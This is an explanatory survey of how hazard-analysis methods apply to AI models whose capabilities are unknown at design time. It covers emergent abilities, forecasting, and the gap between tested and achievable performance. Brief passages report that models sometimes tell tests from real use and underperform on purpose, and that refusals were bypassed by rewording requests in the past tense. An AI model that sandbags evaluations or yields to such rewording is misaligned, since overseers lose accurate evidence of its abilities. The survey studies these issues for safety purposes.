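# Hazard analysis when a system's capabilities are unknown at design time

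## Hazard analysis and the problem of unknown capabilities

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers try to do it before anyone uses the system, while the design is still easy to change. Chemical plants, aircraft, railways and medical devices all go through some form of it. The established methods start from a description of what the system does, but for large AI models that description is incomplete. The developers of a language model know how they trained it and what they hope people will do with it, but they discover much of what it can do by testing it, and users discover more after release. How to analyze a system's safety without a complete description of what it does is an open problem in AI safety.

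Everyday speech blurs the differences between loss, hazard and risk. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system, or those it affects, regard as unacceptable, such as a death, a poisoned river or a stolen database. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. An overflowing tank of caustic liquid is a hazard, and it leads to a loss only if somebody is standing below it. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines risk in the same way but counts as a hazard any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. That would include a worker walking past the tank. The narrower definition is more useful for design, because engineers can control the level in a tank but can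 seldom control who walks past it.

### Three methods applied to a pump and a valve

Suppose a pump moves caustic soda solution from a storage tank, through a valve, into a process vessel. A sensor signals the valve to close when the vessel is 80 percent full. If the level still reaches 95 percent, a separate switch cuts power to the pump. The loss to avoid is chemical burns to a worker, and the hazard is the vessel overflowing.

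In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team with varied expertise divides the plant into short stretches called nodes and writes down the design intent of each. For one node, the intent might be to move 10 cubic metres an hour of 30 percent caustic soda from the tank to the vessel until the vessel is 80 percent full. The team then applies a fixed set of guide words to that statement. Each guide word yields a deviation from the intent, and the team looks for its causes and consequences.

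| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing flows | Pump stopped, or valve stuck shut | The process lacks an ingredient |
| More | Flow continues past 80 percent | Sensor reads low, or valve stuck open | Overflow |
| Reverse | Liquid runs back to the tank | Pump stops while the vessel is under pressure | Vessel contents foul the store |
| As well as | Water arrives with the caustic soda | Someone left a washing line open | Weak solution, unwanted heat |
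| Other than | A different liquid arrives | A driver filled the tank with acid | Violent reaction |

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. The analyst lists each component, its function, the ways it can fail to perform that function, and how each failure affects the rest of the system. For example, a valve that should open on one signal and close on another can stick open, stick shut, leak when closed or close too slowly. Many teams score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. If sticking open scores 9, 3 and 4, its product is 108. If leaking scores 4, 5 and 3, its product is 60, so the team addresses it after sticking open. The product gives a rough ranking and doesn't measure any physical quantity.

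Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. The analyst begins with one unwanted event, here the overflow, and works down to the combinations of causes that would produce it. The vessel overflows if the valve does not shut off the flow AND the high-level switch does not stop the pump. The valve does not shut off the flow if the sensor reads low OR the valve sticks open. Given probabilities for the basic events, the tree gives a number for the top. Take, for illustration, a 1 percent chance in a year that the sensor reads low, a 2 percent chance that the valve sticks, and a 5 percent chance that the switch does not work when the plant needs it:

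P(overflow) = [0.01 + 0.02 − (0.01 × 0.02)] × 0.05 ≈ 0.0015

That is about one overflow in 670 years, provided the failures are independent. If a technician miscalibrated both the sensor and the switch on the same afternoon, the failures would not be independent and the estimate would not hold.

These methods all depend on knowing what the equipment is for and how it works. A HAZOP team needs a design intent to identify deviations, and an FMEA analyst needs a stated function to tell a failed valve from a working one. Fault trees depend on the description less obviously. An analyst can put "overflow" at the top of the tree without knowing what the pump is for, since an overflow is bad whatever the reason for it. But the branches come from the analyst's knowledge of the parts, and an analyst who did not know that the pump could run at double speed would not draw a branch for it.

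### Why a language model has no such description

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, usually with the simple objective of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) remark in *Frontier AI Regulation* that this produces models with surprisingly broad capabilities. The developers then refine the model with examples, ratings and rewards, alternating between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results. No one writes down a list of functions and builds them in at any stage.

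Several AI companies publish behaviour specifications, documents that lay out how a model should act in various situations, and a HAZOP team could treat one as a sort of design intent. A pump, however, has both a design intent, which describes what it should do, and a rating plate, which gives the most it can do. An engineer can check the plate against the size of the impeller and the power of the motor. A behaviour specification describes only what a model should do, and language models have no equivalent of the rating plate.

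No one can yet determine what a general-purpose model can do by inspecting it. The model spreads information across billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, so researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Bengio and colleagues point out that the techniques for looking inside a model need major simplifying assumptions. Testing a model from the outside is also difficult. An engineer who measures a pump at five speeds can interpolate between them because the pump's performance changes smoothly with speed. A language model's score on one task, however, is a poor guide to its score on a similar task, because models can excel at hard tasks and fail at easy ones. There are also too many tasks to test them all, and Anderljung and colleagues call exhaustive testing nearly impossible.

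HAZOP and FMEA teams usually look for failures, and a capability that nobody knows about is not a failure. Suppose a software company puts a language model on its website to answer questions about its product, and customers discover that it can also find exploitable flaws in any code they paste in. No component has broken, and the model correctly did what customers asked. The *International AI Safety Report* defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, but this model did what the user intended, so making it more reliable would increase the hazard.

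Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in a way nobody had documented. Anderljung and colleagues mention this alongside newly discovered abilities, but the two pose very different problems for hazard analysis. A string that produces garbage is an ordinary failure mode, which an FMEA table has a place for even though the analyst had not filled in the row.

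HAZOP comes closer to addressing unknown capabilities, because the guide words "as well as" and "other than" direct the team to things the system might do beyond its intent. For the caustic soda line, a few experienced people can work out in a morning everything else that could come through the pipe, by checking what is stored on the site and which lines connect. The team has no comparable record for working out what else a language model could do. They can write "as well as: something we have not thought of", but that entry, though true, doesn't identify a hazard they can design against.

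A capability is also only one part of a hazard as defined above. In the website example, the hazardous state is that people who would exploit flaws have access to a model that can find them, and nothing is in place to detect this. Some methods use the other parts of that state, such as access and monitoring. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in how controllers act on a process and in the feedback they get from it.

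### Different ways for a capability to be unknown

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because what a language model can do depends on the wording of the request, the tools available, any further training, and how much computation it can use to answer. A useful definition of capability for safety purposes therefore includes everything a system can do under some achievable combination of prompts, tools, further training and computing budget. Under that definition, an ability can be unknown for quite different reasons.

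The mildest case is an ability of a known kind but unknown level. In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Everybody involved knew the danger, but they had no measurement of how much the models would help different people compared with what those people could find on the internet. Researchers can address this with an uplift study, which compares how people do on a task with and without the model. As with a valve whose failure rate nobody has measured, the analyst can at least draw the branch and mark its probability as unknown.

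An unforeseen kind of ability is harder to handle because the analysis has no branch for it. Anderljung and colleagues report that modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, as on a clock face), unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi improved quite suddenly in larger models, while overall error on the training objective fell smoothly. Researchers call such an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and extrapolation from those models did not predict it, though they dispute how real the jumps are. These examples are evidence that a list of abilities drawn up from an earlier model can have gaps, but since none of the skills is dangerous, they don't show that the gaps contain something harmful.

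Sometimes a system already has an ability, but nobody has found the right method to bring it out. The standard example is chain-of-thought prompting. Users discovered that language models solved problems much better if the request included a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". The models had not changed, so anyone could have gotten this improvement from the day of release by typing the phrase. Some writers call such unused abilities a capabilities overhang. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can at a task, in an attempt to find these abilities before others do.

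Finally, people can add abilities to a model after its release. A customer can fine-tune it, or train it further on data for a particular task. A programmer can connect it to a calculator, a search engine or a program that lets it plan and act in many steps. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools in the workshop. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. A hazard analysis that was correct at release can therefore be wrong six months later, even if no one made a mistake.

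There is no sharp line between an ability that a model already has, but that needs the right method to bring it out, and one that it gains later. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, first came from wording prompts a certain way, and developers have since trained models to do it without being told. The distinction is still useful because it helps show who could prevent the change. A developer who sells access to a model can refuse to fine-tune it on certain data, and a company that deploys one can decline to connect it to a payment system. But nobody can withhold the wording of a prompt that brings out an existing ability. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, lose even the power to refuse, because they cannot recall the files and users can fine-tune them on their own machines.

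### Unexpected behaviour and unfamiliar conditions

Unknown capabilities get confused with unknown propensities. A system's capabilities are what it can do if somebody tries to make it do it, while its propensities are what it tends to do when nobody is trying. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the difference. Researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, confirming users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. As far as those tests could show, the fine-tuning had changed how the models behaved in conversation without changing what they could do.

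Observing a model in ordinary use gives an analyst evidence about its propensities, at least in the situations observed, but almost none about what a determined person could extract from it. Capability limits propensity, since no system tends to do what it cannot do. A developer who could show that a model was unable to write working malware would not have to worry about its propensity to do so. When the capability is unknown, the developer needs separate evidence about the propensity.

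The other related problem is unknown operating conditions, for which engineers have a developed answer. An older standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, deals with "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a system in which nothing is faulty. For example, an emergency braking system with a sound camera and sound software may still miss a white trailer against a bright sky because its designers never considered that combination. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

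| | Safe scenarios | Unsafe scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm by test | Improve the function or restrict its use |
| Unknown | Harmless, though nobody has checked | Search by analysis, simulation and road driving |

Engineers search for unsafe scenarios that they don't yet know about. When they find one, they change the vehicle or prohibit its operation in those conditions. They continue until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

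The ISO 21448 grid would only partly fit AI if known and unknown capabilities replaced scenarios. The standard has already dropped the assumption that harm requires a fault, a step that HAZOP and FMEA make awkward. But AI differs in at least two ways. A braking system has a stated function, and the unknowns are in the conditions it will meet on the road, whereas an unknown capability is a gap in the description of the system itself. A test fleet also meets scenarios at roughly the rate that ordinary drivers will, so when it stops finding new ones, that is some evidence that few remain. Dangerous capabilities are found partly because people look for them, so a million harmless conversations are weak evidence of what the next determined user will find. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate abuse of a vehicle's functions out of its scope.

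Language models, like road vehicles, can fail under conditions their designers did not foresee. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have bypassed the refusals just by putting the request in the past tense. Under ISO 21448, this failure of the stated function, refusal, would be an unknown unsafe scenario. It should not be classed as a new capability, because the model already contained the knowledge it revealed, and the developers may well have known that.

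### The problem in AI policy since 2023

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, named this difficulty the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. They wrote that dangerous capabilities "can arise unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after deployment. They also described the difficulty of preventing misuse of a deployed model and the speed at which models spread through copying, imitation and theft. Much of their argument is about how these three problems make one another worse. A developer that does not know all the harms a model could do has to design safeguards that might hold against unknown ones. If it publishes the model's files and a dangerous ability is discovered later, it can no longer restrict access.

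AI regulation had mostly depended on where a system was used, with stricter rules for settings such as policing or power stations. Anderljung and colleagues argued that this would miss dangerous capabilities that emerged among users nobody had thought to regulate. They then made a proposal that was unusual for safety regulation, which was to regulate models that *could* have dangerous capabilities without waiting for proof that they did. Because nobody could determine a model's capabilities from its design, they suggested starting with the amount of computation used in training as a proxy, and mentioned 10^26 arithmetic operations as a figure probably beyond any model of the day.

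Their evidence was limited, and they were fairly open about it. They wrote that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, so their case rested on sudden improvements in harmless skills, the inventiveness of users, and the expectation that progress would continue. In support, they quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a developer must deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. If he is right, this is a problem for any form of hazard analysis, because release is part of the test, and an analysis completed before release will miss the capabilities discovered only through wide use.

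The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and its first edition appeared in January 2025. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) introduced an interim update that October, explaining that the field could change significantly within months, sometimes weeks, and that one publication a year could not keep pace.

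In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues repeat the 2023 claim in cautious form: new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably", and developers cannot always foresee what behaviours will appear when they train a new model. They now put more emphasis on measurement, and describe an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release do not reliably predict what a system will do in the world. Good test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, which alone would reassure a safety analyst. But models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in some experiments they have performed below their ability, so testing could miss a dangerous capability.

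The 2026 edition also casts doubt on the stand-in that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, the amount of computation used in training. Capability gains increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers. Thresholds that count only training computation miss some of these gains, and Bengio and colleagues say they may become less effective as a result.

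A newer body, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, took much the same position when it released its preliminary report in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, as saying that capabilities were outpacing scientific understanding and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. He made the statement in a press release, and it rests more on his authority than on new data.

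The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* deliberately recommends no policy. It lists dozens of risk management practices, including several from older safety engineering, such as bowtie diagrams, probabilistic risk assessment, STPA, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bengio and colleagues add that evidence on how well risk management works for AI in practice remains limited. They note that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold. A caustic soda vessel, for example, might have a maximum acceptable probability of overflow. Computer scientists cannot yet robustly quantify the chance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

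## Emergent capabilities and whether they can be forecast

A developer who could list a model's capabilities before training it could start an ordinary hazard analysis from that list. Before training a model, developers can already predict very accurately how well it will guess the next token on average. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasted this with how poorly anyone can predict a model's particular abilities.

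The measure of average guessing is the pre-training loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a lower loss is better. As developers make models larger, the loss falls along a curve that researchers call a scaling law. For a fixed amount of training data, its usual form is

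L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to results from small models. According to Ganguli and colleagues, real models deviate only slightly from such curves over several orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore estimate the loss of a much larger model by training a few small ones.

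The developer can't predict from the loss what the larger model will be able to do. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent. A plot of only the small models would have shown a flat line near zero. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day. Addition makes up a tiny part of the text that the loss averages over, so a model can improve at it quickly while the loss barely changes.

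### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent ability, as one that smaller models lack and that extrapolating from them would not have predicted. Scores on such an ability stay near chance until training computation reaches some scale, then rise well above chance. The paper collects dozens of cases from earlier work, including the word-unscrambling and Farsi questions that Anderljung and colleagues later cited.

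| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the working | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems, using step-by-step reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10^23 |
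| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 3 × 10^24 |

Current models do all of these tasks easily, but the last row is still instructive. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same general design and more computation. A hazard analyst who had relied on the developers' explanation would have ruled out an ability that more computation was enough to produce.

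Keeping a model below the sizes in the table also does not guarantee that it lacks a capability. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. The word "emergence" is also disputed. In complex-systems science, it refers to a reorganization that allows a new and often simpler description of a system. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that a sudden rise in a test score is a different thing.

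### The mirage objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that sudden jumps in capability come mostly from how researchers score the tests. If an answer has ten independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

| Chance that each step is right | Steps right on average, out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
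|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The same answers from the same models can show steady improvement if a researcher counts correct steps, but almost no improvement and then a surge if the researcher counts only perfect answers. A small test exaggerates the effect. For example, if each question takes ten independent steps and a model has a 0.5 probability of getting each step right, there is an 82 percent chance that it gets every question wrong on a 200-question test, and the researcher may record that the ability is absent.

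Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by asking GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for exact answers, the scores jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the scores improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

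"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92 percent of the cases used either exact string match or multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit. That percentage would be more informative with a count of how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics overall. But rescoring the LaMDA results with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's stated probabilities, made the jumps disappear there too.

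"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment that deliberately produced apparent emergence in small image networks. Reconstruction error fell smoothly as network size increased, but when an image counted as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump on its own, but not that metrics produced all the published jumps.

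Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, warning that exact matching could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still near chance, but they said this didn't let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues were also careful to say that nothing in their paper should be read as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. The public account was less cautious, with an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reporting Schaeffer as saying that people could perhaps consider the concern about emergent capabilities settled.

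### When only a perfect answer does harm

One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, made in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for practical and policy decisions. For example, a program meant to break into a computer fails if any of its ten steps is wrong. On this view, the rise from 0.1 to 60 percent is a real change in danger, and a count of correct steps would understate it.

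The reply is right about a user who gets one attempt and cannot fix mistakes, but many users can retry or correct errors. If p = 0.8, a single attempt works 11 percent of the time. Someone who can tell when an attempt has worked, and who makes twenty independent attempts, has a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Someone who can correct any two wrong steps needs only eight of the ten to be right, which happens in 68 percent of single attempts. The point at which a model becomes dangerous therefore depends on the user, and for skilled or persistent people it comes well before the exact-match score looks alarming, so an analyst needs both scores.

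The reply also supports only the claim that the change is sharp. An analyst who had tracked p as models grew could have roughly predicted the surge in p^10. A forecast of p = 0.8, plus or minus 0.05, puts the chance of getting the whole answer right between 6 and 20 percent, and the relative error grows with longer tasks.

### Jumps that a smoother metric does not remove

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pre-training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four tests were exam questions and maths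 word problems in each language. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, a typical probability of 11 percent for the right token, and then climbed gradually.

They rechecked the two exam tests with continuous metrics. The probability the models gave the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. An improving Brier score can therefore mean that a model has learned to spread its guesses evenly, so the smooth LaMDA curves are weaker evidence against emergence than they look.

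A hazard analyst would have to know a loss threshold in advance to use it. Du and colleagues found this one by looking at models on both sides of it, and a developer whose models all had losses above 2.2 would have seen only chance scores. The threshold also can't be applied to models trained on other text, because their losses are not comparable.

Chance in training is another source of jumps. Training starts from random parameter values, which are set by a number called a seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that could do the longer sums and one of models that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A developer who trains only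 one model at each size, as is normal, sees a jump wherever the results happen to switch from the lower cluster to the upper one. The clusters remained when the researchers scored answers with a continuous measure of error instead of exact matching.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they took two existing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last layers to random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, copies of the smaller model split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at 25 percent or higher, while all copies of the larger one scored around chance or better. The split was again visible in a continuous loss. The result has limited practical significance because the copies near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice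 format, and resetting a few layers only imitates training from scratch.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) covers models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly, at random points in training, when a model learned which earlier tokens to draw on for the task. These models are tiny by current standards, but if the pattern holds for larger ones, a developer could train the same design twice near the threshold for some ability and get that ability in only one of the two models. A forecast would then have to be a probability, and the lack of an ability in a trial model would be weak evidence that the next model will lack it too.

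### Forecasts from smaller models

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast an ability while every available model was still at chance. They noticed that fine-tuning a weak model on a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, so earlier in development, and that more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further. They fine-tuned on smaller and smaller amounts of data, recorded the loss E at which the ability appeared, and fitted the curve

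E(D) = k (ln D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On four standard tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then left the stronger versions out of the fit to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, the method could predict the ability when the first model to have it used 4.3 times as much training computation as the best model in the fit. The factor was 3.9 for school maths problems, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions. If a developer's next model will use ten times the computation of the last one, the warning would come only after training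 had begun.

In a harder trial, Snell and colleagues forecast that Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion, so they could not test the forecast. They note that OpenAI had forecast some abilities across a thousandfold increase in computation, but for tasks where smaller models already had some success. Their results show that whether an ability is predictable depends on the forecasting method. All four abilities were emergent by the definition of Wei and colleagues, but fine-tuning made them forecastable over a short range.

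Forecasts often go wrong even when small models score above chance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. On one common-sense test, scores followed an irregular curve for one research group's models and a smooth curve for another's. The 39 percent figure comes from one set of tests and the methods of the time, so it shouldn't be taken as the share of all capabilities that could ever be forecast.

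Forecasting methods have since improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later test scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, a detail lost in the usual average. Across 66 tasks, it did 44 percent better than a standard curve fitted to average loss.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach most relevant to dangerous abilities. The method gives a model an expert's written solution and records, at each token, how highly the model had ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain it was. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the crucial steps highly, so these measures can improve while its score is still zero. The measures forecast later scores in a training run across an 18-fold increase in computation, with roughly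 half the error of existing methods. To use this for a hazard, an analyst would have to specify the dangerous task and obtain a written solution to it, which would itself need to be kept secure.

Better experiments on small models improve forecasts of loss more than forecasts of capabilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that scaling laws hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters if researchers search thoroughly for good training settings. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size gave no usable law, but trying 256 gave an accurate one. Even then, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate. The paper also relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss on the same training data have the same capabilities, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". A developer could therefore know that two models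 will have the same capabilities without knowing what those capabilities are.

For hazard analysis, an upper limit is more useful than a best guess. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates an approximate limit, a level that few models exceed, using results from many post-trained models. Most of the other forecasts cover only initial training and leave out later gains from tools, prompting and further refinement. An upper limit drawn from past models can be too low if someone finds a better technique.

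### What each answer would give a hazard analyst

People debating emergence conflate three questions: whether the underlying change is smooth, whether anyone can predict it, and whether anyone thought to measure it. An ability that improves smoothly can go unnoticed if nobody measures it, and a sudden jump can still be predictable.

A smooth change would give the analyst something to monitor. In the caustic soda plant, an overflow either happens or doesn't, but the level in the vessel rises steadily, so a sensor at 80 percent gives operators time to act. For a model, the analyst could track how many steps it gets right, or how highly it ranks an expert's next token. The evidence supports this approach for arithmetic and many ordinary tests, but less so for the exam questions that Du and colleagues studied, where even the continuous measures stayed flat until the ability appeared.

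A reliable prediction before the model exists would give the analyst and developer time to prepare safeguards, schedule tests for the stage of training when an ability is likely to appear, or decide not to train the model. Existing methods can make such predictions for particular tasks, but how far ahead they work depends on what smaller models can already do. OpenAI's thousandfold forecasts were for tasks on which the smaller models had some success. For abilities that every available model still lacked, Snell and colleagues could forecast only about 2 to 4 times ahead in computation. That is enough to help decide when to test, but not to justify skipping a test because the ability is forecast to be absent.

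Both of these depend on somebody having chosen the task. In one experiment, Ganguli and colleagues used language models to recommend products or media to users. It took very little effort to make the models work as simple recommendation systems, and larger models did better. The ability grew gradually, and a researcher with the right test could have plotted its growth, but it had gone largely unstudied because few researchers had thought to look for it.

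All the forecasting studies above started from a predefined set of tasks. In a hazard analysis, their results would put probabilities on branches the analyst had already drawn. A developer can therefore estimate some of the capabilities on a list before training, but cannot tell how many are missing from it. Finding the missing ones requires a wider search, in which people try the model on tasks outside the forecast.

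## What testing and later use reveal about a model's capabilities

Once a model exists, its developer can test it instead of forecasting what it will do. But a test score shows only what one team got the model to do, and a hazard analyst needs to know what other people could get it to do, including people with more money or patience than the testers.

It helps to keep these two quantities apart. Take any task with a score, and let R stand for the resources somebody can spend on it: money, time, skill, computing power, tools and data. C(R) is the best result that any method affordable with R would get from the model. M is the best result anyone has obtained so far within those resources. Leaving aside errors in the test itself,

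M ≤ C(R)

and the elicitation gap is C(R) − M. An evaluator can measure M. Nobody can measure C(R), because "any method" includes methods that nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose a tester with $1,000 gets a model to solve 40 of 100 hacking exercises, and a month later a student with the same budget rewrites the prompt and gets it to solve 55. The model could have solved at least 55 on that budget all along. The measured score is now 15 points closer to the best score possible for $1,000, but neither person knows how large the remaining gap is.

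M can also overstate what a model can do. A model that guesses on multiple-choice questions will sometimes score well by chance, and a model whose training text contained the answers may be reciting them. Evaluators can deal with these errors by repeating the test or writing new questions, but neither step reveals what the model could do with a method that nobody tried.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

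One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, because only one practical method has to work. Showing that it can't requires ruling out every practical method, and each failed test rules out only one.

Repeating a failed test provides only limited evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a method fails in all n attempts, an evaluator can be about 95 percent confident that its success rate is below 3/n, which is 1 percent after 300 failures. But the bound applies only to the prompt, scaffold and budget tested, and even at a 1 percent success rate, users who can retry hundreds of times would probably succeed at least once. Developers who argue that a model is safe because it is unable to do harm therefore have a harder claim to prove than someone arguing that it can.

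### Measuring an improvement in training compute

By 2023, researchers had published many ways to get more out of a finished model, but they had measured them on different tests. There was no obvious way to tell whether giving a model a calculator was worth more than giving it a better prompt. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called these techniques post-training enhancements and converted their benefits into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

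1. Train a model with an amount of computation T and record its score without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and record the new, higher score.
3. Estimate T′, the computation it would take to train a model that reached the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide T′ by T.

One example is a verifier, a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge solutions. The model writes 100 solutions to a maths problem, and the verifier picks the one it rates most likely to be right. A model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier beat a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

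| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A great many organisations that could not afford to train a model 26 times larger could afford a verifier.

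The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other people's results, which mostly gave lower bounds. Their figure for step-by-step reasoning is probably too high, because the largest model in that comparison had too little training for its size, and data from other models gave much lower estimates. The gain from an enhancement can also change with model size. Combining two enhancements probably yields less than the product of their separate gains.

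A very large gain may only mean that more training barely raises scores on the test, so that any technique that helps looks equivalent to an enormous amount of training. For one set of hard maths problems, a fitted line gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with majority voting (submitting the most common of many answers). Davidson and colleagues themselves thought some of these figures were implausibly high. The measure has no meaning for a task like browsing the web, since no amount of training would let a model do it without a browser.

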